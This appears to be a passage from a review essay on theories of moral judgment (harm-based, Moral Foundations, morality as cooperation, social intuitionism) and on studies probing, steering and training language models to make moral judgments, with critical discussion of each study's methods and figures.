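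In experiments published in 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward found that people automatically perceived victims even in wrongs designed to be harmless. Schein and Gray later reported that harm was the kind of moral wrong that came to mind most readily for both liberals and conservatives. These results are evidence that harm is central to moral thought, but weaker evidence that perceiving harm leads people to judge an act wrong. If people see a victim because they already think the act is wrong, a model that takes harm as its input needs some other explanation for that judgment. Gray and Schein accept that perceived harm and moral judgment influence each other, which is plausible but makes it hard to say what the model's input should be.

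Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues' theory, morality as cooperation, uses evolutionary game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. Each solves a type of problem. For example, if two people want the same field and fighting would harm each of them more than the field would benefit them, a rule that the first to occupy it keeps it can leave both better off. Because the theory explains why each behaviour is on the list, it is harder to add new ones arbitrarily.

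Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral evaluations of these seven behaviours. In 99.9% of cases, people considered the behaviour good. This is impressive evidence that cooperation is widely thought moral, but it doesn't show that everything moral is cooperative, because they searched only for cooperative behaviours. In one comparison, a questionnaire designed for Curry's theory predicted generosity and cooperation better than the revised foundations questionnaire did, perhaps partly because it includes questions about cooperation.

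Curry's list does not settle conflicts between its items. A manager who hires a less qualified cousin helps family but treats the other applicants unfairly, and game theory does not determine whether family or fairness should count for more.

### Is impurity a kind of harm?

The case of the man with the frozen chicken is a useful test because the three theories describe it differently. In Moral Foundations Theory, he violates sanctity. Gray and Schein would expect people who condemn him to see some harm, perhaps to the man himself or to anyone who shares the dinner. Curry's list has no item for purity, so his theory must either connect the act to a problem of cooperation or predict that people will not judge it morally.

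Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that stories of this kind bias the comparison. They found that the purity stories psychologists use tend to be stranger and less severe than the harm stories. If people judge the two kinds of story differently, the cause may be strangeness or severity rather than a separate foundation. This criticism of the experiments is fair, but it would be weaker if strangeness were part of what makes an act seem impure, because removing the strange cases would then also remove some of the purity.

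Foundations theorists have replied that Gray and Schein attack a caricature of their theory and keep changing what dyadic morality claims. They also point to studies in which people judge purity violations differently from harm. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, for example, found in 2011 that innocent intentions excused people less for purity violations such as incest than for harm. Not knowing does more to excuse someone who poisons a friend than someone who sleeps with a sibling. Graham and colleagues argue more generally that single-principle theories often gain elegance by leaving out part of what they should explain.

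Whether the chicken case is a counterexample to the dyadic theory depends on how harm is defined. It is one if harm means physical or emotional injury. If harm includes any damage an observer perceives, even to a soul or to society, the theory can cover the case, but a modeller then has to predict when observers will perceive such damage. That prediction would probably need information about disgust, religion and sexual norms, much of which the sanctity variable was meant to supply. Young and Saxe's finding raises a different problem for both sides, because it suggests that the kind of violation changes how much intention matters. If so, a model cannot calculate a sanctity score and an intention score separately and add them.

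### Foundation profiles of language models

Researchers have given the same instruments to language models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 of the vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared their ratings with those from Clifford and colleagues' representative sample of American adults.

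The models ranked the vignettes in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap for loyalty. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Most of these models have since been replaced, so this trend may matter more than the exact profiles.

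Kirgis also checked whether models that gave severe ratings on one foundation did so on others. Ratings for loyalty, authority and sanctity were strongly correlated, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Ratings for care and fairness were not strongly correlated with each other, and care was strongly correlated with sanctity and authority, which the theory does not predict. Kirgis suspects that companies train their models to avoid anything toxic, whichever foundation it involves. He acknowledges that his data cannot show where the differences come from, and that he had only one human sample for comparison.

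### Looking inside the models

A rating does not show how a language model represents the foundations, or whether it represents them separately. When a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for foundations in the activations of 14 models. For each foundation, they averaged the activations for scenarios that violate it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which violated other foundations or only social norms. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations.

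The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had only learned to predict text, the directions for all five foundations separated the relevant posts from the rest. Some of the separations may have been weak, since the lower limit reported for the AUC is 0.55. The AUC is the chance that a relevant post scores higher than an irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. Later training changed this existing pattern, making care easier to separate in one Llama model and all five foundations harder to separate in one Qwen model.

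Yu, Yi and colleagues also added each direction to a model's activations while it answered the revised questionnaire, which raised its agreement with the corresponding items. Subtracting the direction lowered agreement. The effect was close to proportional to the size of the change to the activations in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is good evidence that the directions can influence what a model writes about its values. But the questionnaire covers general values, so the experiment does not show that the directions determine verdicts on particular acts.

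They conclude that the separate directions support pluralism over theories based only on harm. This conclusion seems too strong, because they calculated one direction for each foundation, so the number of directions came from Moral Foundations Theory and not from the models. The same method would probably find different directions for burns and broken bones, even though both are harms.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a related tool called a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. If **h** is the list of activations for a sentence, it calculates

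*P*(moral) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

where **w** is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. He trained one probe for each of six foundations, at every layer of a small open model called OLMo-2 1B. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence involved the foundation and the other was similar but morally neutral. All six probes classified new sentences perfectly at their best layer, although there were only 16 test sentences per foundation.

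The weights matter more here than the accuracy because **w** is a direction that can be compared with others. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If the model had only one general signal for morality, the cosines between the six moral directions should be close to 1. They averaged 0.26 at a middle layer, so the directions were mostly distinct but had something in common. The cosines between directions for six non-moral features, such as tense and grammaticality, averaged only 0.013. A dyadic theorist might take the common part to be harm, but it could also be emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two.

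He found no sign that the model groups foundations into individualizing and binding ones. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so his test could not have reached the usual level of significance whatever the data were. In a more direct test, he used an algorithm to cluster the moral activations of a larger model without giving it the foundations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between clusters and foundations and 0 is the match expected by chance, the best result was 0.032.

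An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a category in a form that a simple formula can read. Because the researcher chooses the labels, it does not show that the model itself relies on that category, and probes for Curry's seven kinds of cooperation might work just as well. Nor does it show that the model uses the information when it makes a judgment. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the judgment changes more than it does when a random direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing and adding directions in the larger model but did not compare them with random ones, and he treats the results as preliminary.

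### When two foundations conflict

In one of Reblitz-Richardson's test cases, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The act serves care and violates authority. A list of foundations identifies both concerns but does not determine whether the nurse acted wrongly.

Suppose the case scores +3 on care and −2 on authority. (The scores are invented, and in practice people do not always agree even on which foundations a text involves.) One observer weights both foundations at 1, and another gives authority a weight of 2. Their verdicts depend on how the model combines the scores.

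| Rule for combining the scores | Equal weights | Authority counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weighted scores | permissible (+1) | wrong (−1) |
| Any serious violation makes the act wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Care takes priority | permissible | permissible |

Moral Foundations Theory is compatible with all three rules, and neither the questionnaires nor the vignettes can be used to distinguish between these rules. Each questionnaire item concerns one foundation, so a high score for care does not indicate how much authority a person would give up for it. Clifford and colleagues likewise chose vignettes that each correspond strongly to a single foundation. In Liu and colleagues' list, naming the foundations is one step toward a judgment, not a formula for reaching it.

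The activations do not supply the missing rule. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 types of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations, and measured how much of each dilemma's direction was a mixture of the two foundations involved. The average was about 12% at the best layer, compared with 4% for foundations not involved. The two foundations contributed almost equally, which he takes to mean that the model represents the conflict and not a resolved judgment. But he trained the probes to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, not acceptable acts from wrong ones, so their training would not have led them to detect a verdict even if the model had one.

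To find the rule, researchers would have to vary the two concerns independently, as Crockett and colleagues did with money and electric shocks. Researchers could change how long the patient would suffer and how important the protocol is. Enough suffering should outweigh any protocol if observers add weighted scores, but no amount should change their verdict if they treat any serious violation as making the act wrong.

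Even then, the care and authority scores might not be independent. Hospitals restrict painkillers largely to protect patients, so the protocol's authority depends partly on care. A paperwork rule's authority would not depend on care in the same way, but a model that adds the scores would treat the two violations alike if both scored −2 on authority.

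## What does sentiment add to a moral judgment?

Moral sentiment, the last component on Liu and colleagues' list, can mean the feeling of the person judging an act, the speaker's attitude towards the act, or the tone of the words. Suppose someone writes online, "They beat up the new boy. Brilliant!" A reader may feel angry, while the writer apparently approves. The tone is mixed, since "brilliant" is positive and "beat up" is negative. Psychologists usually mean the judge's feeling, but Liu and colleagues mean the speaker's attitude. A program that counts positive and negative words measures only the tone.

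### Feeling first, reasons afterwards

The idea that moral judgment comes from feeling goes back to British philosophers of the 18th century, above all David Hume. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) summarises Hume's argument that we can learn through reason that an action will kill many innocent people, but reason alone gives us no grounds to reject the action unless we care about them. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field in the late 20th century, thought instead that people make moral judgments by reasoning, and that feelings are at most something they take into account.

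Haidt's social intuitionist model puts intuition first. A moral intuition is a judgment that appears suddenly in someone's mind, with a sense of good or bad but no awareness of having weighed any evidence. The model has four main links:

1. **Intuitive judgment.** A situation triggers an intuition, which directly causes the judgment.
2. **Post hoc reasoning.** When someone asks for a justification, the person looks for reasons to support the judgment already made.
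3. **Reasoned persuasion.** Those reasons may trigger new intuitions in other people.
4. **Social persuasion.** Other people may also change their judgments just because someone they know has made one.

Through two further links, people can reason their way to a judgment or reach a new intuition by private reflection, but Haidt thinks both are less common. He offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. It is a diagram of causes in which most judgments come through the first link, but it has no rule for which situations trigger which intuitions. The moral foundations that Haidt and Joseph proposed three years later partly fill this gap.

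In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) argues that distinguishing moral violations, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as playing with food, takes both knowledge of which acts are forbidden and an emotional response. Even young children tend to draw this distinction, and to think that nobody could change the rule against hitting. On this account, people treat a forbidden act as a breach of convention if it doesn't upset them, and they can find something upsetting, such as the sight of a wound, without judging it wrong if no rule forbids it.

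The theory predicts that people will treat a disgusting breach of etiquette, such as spitting at the table, more like a moral violation than a conventional one, and Nichols found this in an experiment. *On the genealogy of norms* (Nichols, 2002) adds historical evidence that 16th-century etiquette rules were much more likely to survive if they prohibited something disgusting. Rottman and Kelemen (2012) apply the theory's two parts to how children learn that an act is impure. Children could come to regard the act as unnatural, find it disgusting, or both.

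However, disgust may not be what makes spitting seem immoral. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes a study of people's reactions to someone spitting into a napkin at a dinner party. Participants' views on whether the act had a bad effect on anyone predicted their moral judgments better than their disgust did.

### Judging without a reason

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong. When they mention inbreeding or emotional harm, the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, and many end up saying that they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

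Their original study, which they never published in a journal, had about 30 participants, all students at the University of Virginia. Only 20% accepted the siblings' behaviour at first, and 32% by the end of the interview. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the other tasks, which included a story about cannibalism and an offer of juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach.

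In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people did have a reason, because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate its claims from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. None changed their minds, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out this inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm were possible.

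The third study had 53 students. Only 14 of them both believed that the act was harmless and held that harmless acts are not wrong, and ten of these 14 approved of it. In interviews, only one of the other four maintained his disapproval without being able to reconcile it with his beliefs. Royzman and colleagues report this as 1 in 53. The other 39 students' beliefs already excluded them, so 1 in 14 seems fairer, but either figure is far below the 68% that the original study suggested. One weakness is that students answered the questions about harm four weeks after judging the act. Royzman and colleagues accept that some may have believed in the harm because they already condemned the siblings.

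McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that these criteria exclude too many people. They counted participants as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". For the incest story, 17% of 42 Chinese participants and 18% of 181 Indian participants chose it. For pushing the man in the footbridge case, the figures were 21% and 26%.

The trolley result makes dumbfounding weaker evidence for Haidt's theory. Pushing the man kills him, which is an obvious reason to object, and people who fail to name that reason may still have relied on it. Mikhail similarly compares moral judgment to grammar, whose rules people can follow without being able to state them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* instead attributes dumbfounding to people learning to classify taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing why. Dumbfounding therefore shows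 that people sometimes cannot report the basis of their judgments, but that basis could be a feeling, an unstated rule or a habit of classification.

### Does disgust make judgments harsher?

Guglielmo separates the claim that reasoning comes after judgment from the claim that emotions or intuitions directly guide judgment. Experimenters can test the second claim by inducing a feeling unrelated to the act being judged and seeing whether the judgment changes. Disgust suits this test because, unlike anger, it often arises when nobody has done anything wrong.

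*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), by Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, reports four experiments that induced disgust with a bad smell, a filthy work area, a memory of something disgusting and a film clip. In all four, disgusted participants judged wrongdoing more harshly than a control group did, although in the last three the effect depended on how much attention people paid to their bodily sensations. In an earlier study, researchers hypnotized participants to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word such as "often", and the participants judged acts more harshly when the description contained that word. But other researchers failed to replicate several results of this kind.

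Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was a *d* of 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be less than 0.2 points. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results. A statistical correction for this bias reduced the estimate to −0.01. The correction relies on assumptions about the missing studies, but even the uncorrected effect is too small to support the idea that a passing feeling of disgust drives moral judgment.

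People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. Landy and Goodwin had already suggested that such a link could run from harshness to disgust, because people who judge harshly may pay more attention to other people's poor hygiene and so feel disgust more often.

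None of this rules out Haidt's main claim, which is about the feeling the act itself arouses. But Landy and Goodwin regard the experiments on unrelated disgust as arguably the best evidence that emotion largely drives moral judgment, and that evidence now looks weak. A modeller can probably ignore unrelated disgust. A feeling aroused by the act is harder to leave out, but the model would have to predict it from a description of the act, and so would need most of the information about harm, intention and norms that other theories use.

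### Praising and condemning the same act

The speaker's attitude matters when judging a remark, but not when judging the act it describes. "It was brilliant that they beat up the new boy" and "It was vicious of them to beat up the new boy" describe the same act, so the answer to whether the beating was wrong should be the same for both. The answers to whether the remark is acceptable should be opposite, and no analysis of the act alone can produce that difference.

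A simple rule, invented here for illustration, is to multiply the speaker's attitude by the moral value of the act:

*m* = *a* × *v*,

where *a* runs from −1 (strong condemnation) to +1 (strong approval), *v* runs from −1 (very wrong) to +1 (very good), and a positive *m* means that the remark is acceptable. The scores in the table are also invented.

| Remark | Tone of the words | Attitude (*a*) | Act (*v*) | Result (*m*) |
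|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was brilliant that they beat up the new boy." | mixed | +1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "It was vicious of them to beat up the new boy." | negative | −1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| "Only a fool hands in a lost wallet." | negative | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The rule gives sensible answers here, and it separates the last two remarks, which a program that measured only tone would treat alike. It can also score attitudes towards other attitudes. If a teacher condemns a pupil for praising the beating, the praise scores −0.8 and the condemnation reverses the sign, giving +0.8.

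Irony is harder to score. If the new boy's mother writes "They beat up the new boy. Brilliant!", her attitude is −1 and the remark should score +0.8, but a literal reading gives −0.8. The multiplication is still correct, but the program has to infer her attitude from who she is and what she is likely to think.

The score also doesn't distinguish neutral reporting from indifference. A news report of the beating has an attitude of 0, so it scores 0, which seems reasonable. But a bystander who films the attack and comments, with no sign of concern, that they are beating up the new boy also scores 0, and many people would find that indifference objectionable. Praise for a morally neutral act, such as drinking tea, scores 0 as well.

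The rule also has no way to combine the scores of several acts in one reply. Suppose someone writes, "I'm glad you told the teacher, and I'm glad your brother broke the bully's arm." If telling the teacher scores +0.5 and breaking the arm scores −0.7, the average is −0.1, which is almost neutral, although many readers would object strongly to the second half. Using the lowest score would avoid this, but then one bad remark would give an otherwise helpful reply a low score.

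Finally, the rule covers attitudes towards acts but not towards people. In Chen and colleagues' example, "let's donate a boat for them to go home" is hostile to immigrants, but the rule would accept it because it expresses approval of a donation, which is usually a good act.

### Adding emotions to a story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional wording changes a language model's judgments. They took 4,678 situations involving contested norms from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of 12 and wrote a version with each. For example, the positive version of one situation was "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and the negative version began with "Feeling remorse" instead. Seven language models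 rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

A second set contained 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. Two claims in each group were reasonable, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, and two were unreasonable, such as expecting it after cheating on him. Saim and Jiang counted a "flip" when adding an emotion reversed which pair had the higher average rating. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

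| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Groups flipped, positive | Groups flipped, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |

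Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them. Saim and Jiang report that emotions reversed up to 20% of judgments. That is the highest figure for any model, and it counts groups of four claims, not single judgments. Under their formula, a reversal can be an improvement if the model originally rated the unreasonable claims higher.

The more capable models generally changed less. This was true within both the Llama pair and the Qwen pair, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed. Size is only a rough guide, since GPT-OSS-20B flipped about as often as some of the 8B models. More capable models have appeared since, and they may be even less affected if the trend continues.

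Four people also rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the language models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not shift systematically as the models do. Four raters are too few to establish this, especially as their responses to negative emotions varied widely.

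The experiment also differs from the disgust studies, in which the judge's feeling had nothing to do with the act. Here the feeling belongs to the narrator who performs the act, so it can be relevant to the judgment. Some versions began with "Out of" and an emotion, which gives the narrator's motive. Someone who acts out of compassion may deserve a better rating than someone who acts out of anger.

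The effect of remorse is evidence that the language models responded to more than tone. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it generally raised their ratings, perhaps because it shows that the narrator recognises a wrong. It also raised the ratings of all four human raters. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse and relief, however, the average shift in every model followed the tone of the emotion, though only barely in some models.

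The claims about what people deserve are better evidence of sensitivity to wording. Whether someone can reasonably expect dinner on an anniversary hardly depends on whether she feels joy or disgust, yet adding an emotion changed the ratings and sometimes their order. The instructions may have contributed, because the models saw all three versions together and were told to consider how much acceptability changes when emotions are added. The results seem to reflect both reasonable inferences about the narrator and sensitivity to emotional words, so they do not show a counterpart to a human judge's feeling. Researchers could separate the inferences from the sensitivity to words by showing each version on its own and giving the emotion to a passer-by who has no part in the story.

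## What happens when a language model is taught all four steps?

One way to teach a language model to make moral judgments is to train it on thousands of texts, each labelled with the right answer. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained this way generalise poorly to new cases because of how they learn what words mean.

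In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth proposed that words have similar meanings if they occur in similar contexts. Language models rely on much the same idea to learn meaning. This works well for "doctor" and "physician", but the moral significance of a remark often depends on something the speaker leaves out. "He left the baby in the bath and went out" differs by one word from "He left the towel in the bath and went out". The first sentence shares almost no wording with "She lets her toddler play beside an open well", which describes the same kind of negligence. A model that went only by wording would group the two bath sentences together.

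Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. They looked for it with a diagnostic called the Representational Likelihood Algorithm, which uses a model's activations as its representations of texts. If training helps through similarity, a model should improve mainly on new texts whose representations resemble those of training texts with the same answer. Suppose a new remark has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a harmless training example and 0.5 with a harmful one. A model that relies on similarity will tend to treat the remark as harmless, whatever it implies.

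Liu and colleagues compared moral tasks with sentiment analysis, in which a model classifies texts as positive or negative, often from little more than the words themselves. Training improved performance on both through a similar mechanism, but training on moral tasks did more damage to the models' general ability to predict text. The researchers attribute this damage to the spurious associations that the models had to learn.

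How serious the dilemma is depends on what the model's representations contain. If a model already represents the danger to the baby, similarity could lead it to the right answer. Using probes, Reblitz-Richardson found some information about moral foundations in a small model's activations, so at least part of the information needed for a moral judgment may already be there.

### The four steps

If the important information is missing from the text, an obvious remedy is to write it out. Xi Chen and Shuo Wang had already found that a chain of written inferences improved language models' recognition of highly implicit toxic language by 12% to 20%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, applied the idea to moral judgment. In a later version of the paper, the inferences follow four steps:

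1. **Action.** Identify what the text says or implies that someone does. Moral evaluation needs a target, and this step provides one.
2. **Consequence.** State what would happen if someone carried out the action. Liu and colleagues regard moral judgment as an evaluation of an action's outcome, and they point out that moral norms often concern physical or emotional harm to others.
3. **Moral foundations.** Explain which foundations the consequence affects. The foundations are abstract, so the explanation has to say what they mean in this situation. A rule against hurting others forbids pushing a child over in a playground and emotional abuse in an adult relationship.
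4. **Sentiment.** Identify the attitude that the text expresses towards the action. The model has to judge what somebody said, and people can mention a harmful act in order to condemn it.

The third step provides what linguists call a metapragmatic link, a connection between a piece of language and a social quality. People learn to connect "thank you" with politeness, for example, through years of dealing with others. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model has no such experience, so it needs to see the connection in writing.

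The table applies the steps to their remark about laundry detergent and to an invented warning.

| Step | "Brush your teeth with laundry detergent." | "Never brush your teeth with laundry detergent." |
|---|---|---|
| Action | brushing teeth with detergent | brushing teeth with detergent |
| Consequence | the detergent may poison the person | the detergent may poison the person |
| Foundations | care, because the person's health is at risk | care, because the person's health is at risk |
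| Sentiment | recommends the action | opposes the action |
| Judgment of the remark | unacceptable | acceptable |

The first three answers are the same for both remarks. Only the attitude differs, and that difference reverses the verdict, as in the rule that multiplies attitude by the value of the act.

This procedure specifies which questions to answer but not how to answer them. The second step requires the knowledge that detergent is poisonous, which the model must already have or acquire in training. The procedure also does not settle conflicts between foundations, such as the nurse's dilemma over the painkiller. Its emphasis on outcomes makes failed attempts hard to judge, because the second question does not cover what the agent wanted.

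Liu and colleagues have changed the steps between versions. The earlier version of the paper has no separate question about sentiment and uses three sequences of three questions, one sequence per task. *Moral Pragmatics in Language Models* (2025), a project page for trained models that judge replies, describes a six-step process. No linguistic theory establishes which sequence is right, so support for any of them has to come from experiments.

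### Training on the Moral Integrity Corpus

The experiments use the Moral Integrity Corpus (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which was built from 38,000 pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's reply. It includes 99,000 rules of thumb, one-sentence norms that can explain why a reply seems acceptable or problematic, such as "It is good to keep in touch with friends". The rules have labels for nine moral and social attributes. Ziems and colleagues wanted to help researchers study the moral assumptions in chatbots' replies, and say they did not intend the corpus to settle moral questions.

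Some of the labels are hard to interpret. In one example, somebody asks whether people soil themselves when they are terrified, and the chatbot replies that it has never heard of this but supposes it is possible. The example is labeled with the rule of thumb that soiling ourselves is wrong, the moral foundation "care", and the judgment that the reply "agrees". But the reply takes no position on whether soiling oneself is wrong, so it isn't clear what the judgment is about.

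Liu and colleagues used only the 26% of items in the corpus on which all annotators agreed. They trained models on 5,000, 10,000 or all 23,500 of these items. (The tables in the later version of the paper misprint the last number as 235000.) They had DeepSeek's chat model, a much larger language model, answer their questions about the items, and used its answers as training text. The results here come from the earlier version, in which they trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. They chose small models because a strong result from a weak model would be better evidence for the method.

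In the first of three tasks, the model read a rule of thumb and named the foundations behind it, working from the action to its consequence and then to the foundations. A rule of thumb is the easiest input because a person has already put the moral point into words.

In the second task, the model read a prompt, a reply and the correct foundations, then labelled the reply "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". It first defined the foundations, then worked out what the reply meant in context, and then explained whether that meaning upheld or violated the foundations. Context matters because a reply such as "some people are built that way" could be an insult or an excuse. As an answer to a question about whether fat people have hard or soft stomachs, it means only that bodies naturally vary.

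The third task was the closest to ordinary use. The model received the prompt, the reply and the definitions of all six foundations, and had to identify which foundations were involved before judging the reply.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained baseline models to give the answer without any inference. One baseline was given only the rule of thumb or the conversation, and the other was also given the definitions of the foundations in the first task and the correct foundations in the second. The table shows the better of the two baselines in each case. Accuracy on the first task is averaged over rules with one, two and three foundations.

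| Model | Training items | Naming foundations: baseline | Naming foundations: with inference | Judging replies: baseline | Judging replies: with inference | Inferring foundations, then judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5,000 | 56.7% | 85.1% | 15.1% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| 1B | 10,000 | 49.5% | 78.4% | 49.8% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| 1B | 23,500 | 56.0% | 77.0% | 31.8% | 63.9% | 60.4% |
| 3B | 5,000 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 30.4% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
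| 3B | 10,000 | 50.5% | 69.1% | 25.2% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| 3B | 23,500 | 68.4% | 78.9% | 39.0% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

The models trained with inferences did better in every comparison. Their accuracy also fell less when rules involved several foundations. With 5,000 training items, the 1B model's accuracy fell from 89% on rules with one foundation to 81% on rules with three, while the better baseline's fell from 70% to 46%.

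Random guessing would get about a third of the three-way judgments right, so 60% to 68% is clearly better than chance. The result is less impressive given that Liu and colleagues had kept only items on which people agreed, where a perfect model could presumably score close to 100%.

### Does the improvement come from the steps?

DeepSeek was given the answers that it explained. In the last question of the first task, it received the correct foundations and had to explain why the consequence was relevant to them. In the last question of the second, it received the correct judgment and had to explain it. The training text therefore consists of justifications for answers that people had already chosen, much like the post hoc reasoning in Haidt's model.

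Some of the justifications are strained. One conversation is about why video players do not show the time of day in the control bar, and the reply explains that the bar only counts elapsed time. The label was loyalty, so DeepSeek wrote that the control bar keeps a promise to its "in-group of users". For a rule of thumb about printing money, it wrote that inflation violates sanctity because a stable monetary system should be pure. A small model trained on such examples may learn to defend any foundation it names, even one that does not fit.

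Because the prompts contained the labels, the small models could have copied the answers if DeepSeek's text was included in the test inputs. This does not seem to have happened in the third task. Liu and colleagues write that the correct foundations were available only during training, and they describe the models completing their own inferences in the test. For the first two tasks, their formula treats the inference as part of the input, and they do not say whether DeepSeek or the small models wrote it for the test items. The scores suggest that the small models did. DeepSeek's text states the correct foundations, so a model given that text should have scored far higher than 69% to 85%. The third task is still the safest evidence, since the models had no human labels to help them.

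A bigger problem is that the baselines learned only from the labels, while the models trained with inferences also saw several sentences by DeepSeek, a far more capable model, for every item. The improvement could come from the four steps, from knowledge in DeepSeek's sentences, or from the practice of writing something before answering. To find out which steps matter, researchers would have to remove them one at a time and retrain the models, and neither version of the paper reports such an experiment. It might show, for example, that the consequence accounts for most of the improvement and the foundations add little.

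Some evidence suggests that other structures help too. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that explicit moral structure in a prompt consistently improved language models' accuracy and coherence. The largest gains came from reasoning from first principles and from combining care ethics with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Small models could also learn structured moral reasoning from larger ones. These results make it less likely that the benefit depends on the particular steps Liu and colleagues chose, though they do not show that those steps were the wrong ones.

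The baselines for judging replies were also suspiciously weak. Guessing at random among the three permitted answers would be right a third of the time, but nine of the 12 baseline scores were below that, and the lowest was 8%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a wide gap between the wording of a conversation and its moral meaning. A score of 8% suggests that something else went wrong, perhaps that the model often failed to produce one of the permitted answers. A better comparison would be a rule that always gives the most common answer. If 60% of the replies had the same label, that rule would do about as well as the models in the third task.

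More training data did not reliably help either. The 1B model's accuracy at naming foundations fell from 85% with 5,000 items to 77% with 23,500. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same amount of training changes less of what a larger model has already learned. That might explain why the 3B model was not always better than the 1B model, but not why the 1B model got worse with more data. Chance may have contributed, since they trained each model three times and reported only the best result. The models may also learn the format of the inferences from the first few thousand examples and gain little from the rest.

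Liu and colleagues tested whether the models use the foundations they name. In the third task, they let a model finish its inference, replaced the foundations it had chosen with the correct ones, and had it complete the remaining steps. Accuracy rose consistently. Chen and colleagues later ran a similar test on the 3B model, and its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 67.6%. So the foundations seem to influence the judgment, but only slightly. A stricter test would insert foundations unrelated to the conversation and check whether accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues decided against random replacements because the annotators had marked only the most relevant foundations, and a situation may involve all six to some degree.

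Accuracy also depended on how often a foundation appeared in training. About 40% of the training situations involved care, and the models judged new cases about care fairly well but did much worse on sanctity. A model that had learned a general procedure should depend less on seeing many similar cases, so the inferences may reduce the pragmatic dilemma without removing it. Liu and colleagues see the imbalance as a shortage of data and expect a balanced corpus to help.

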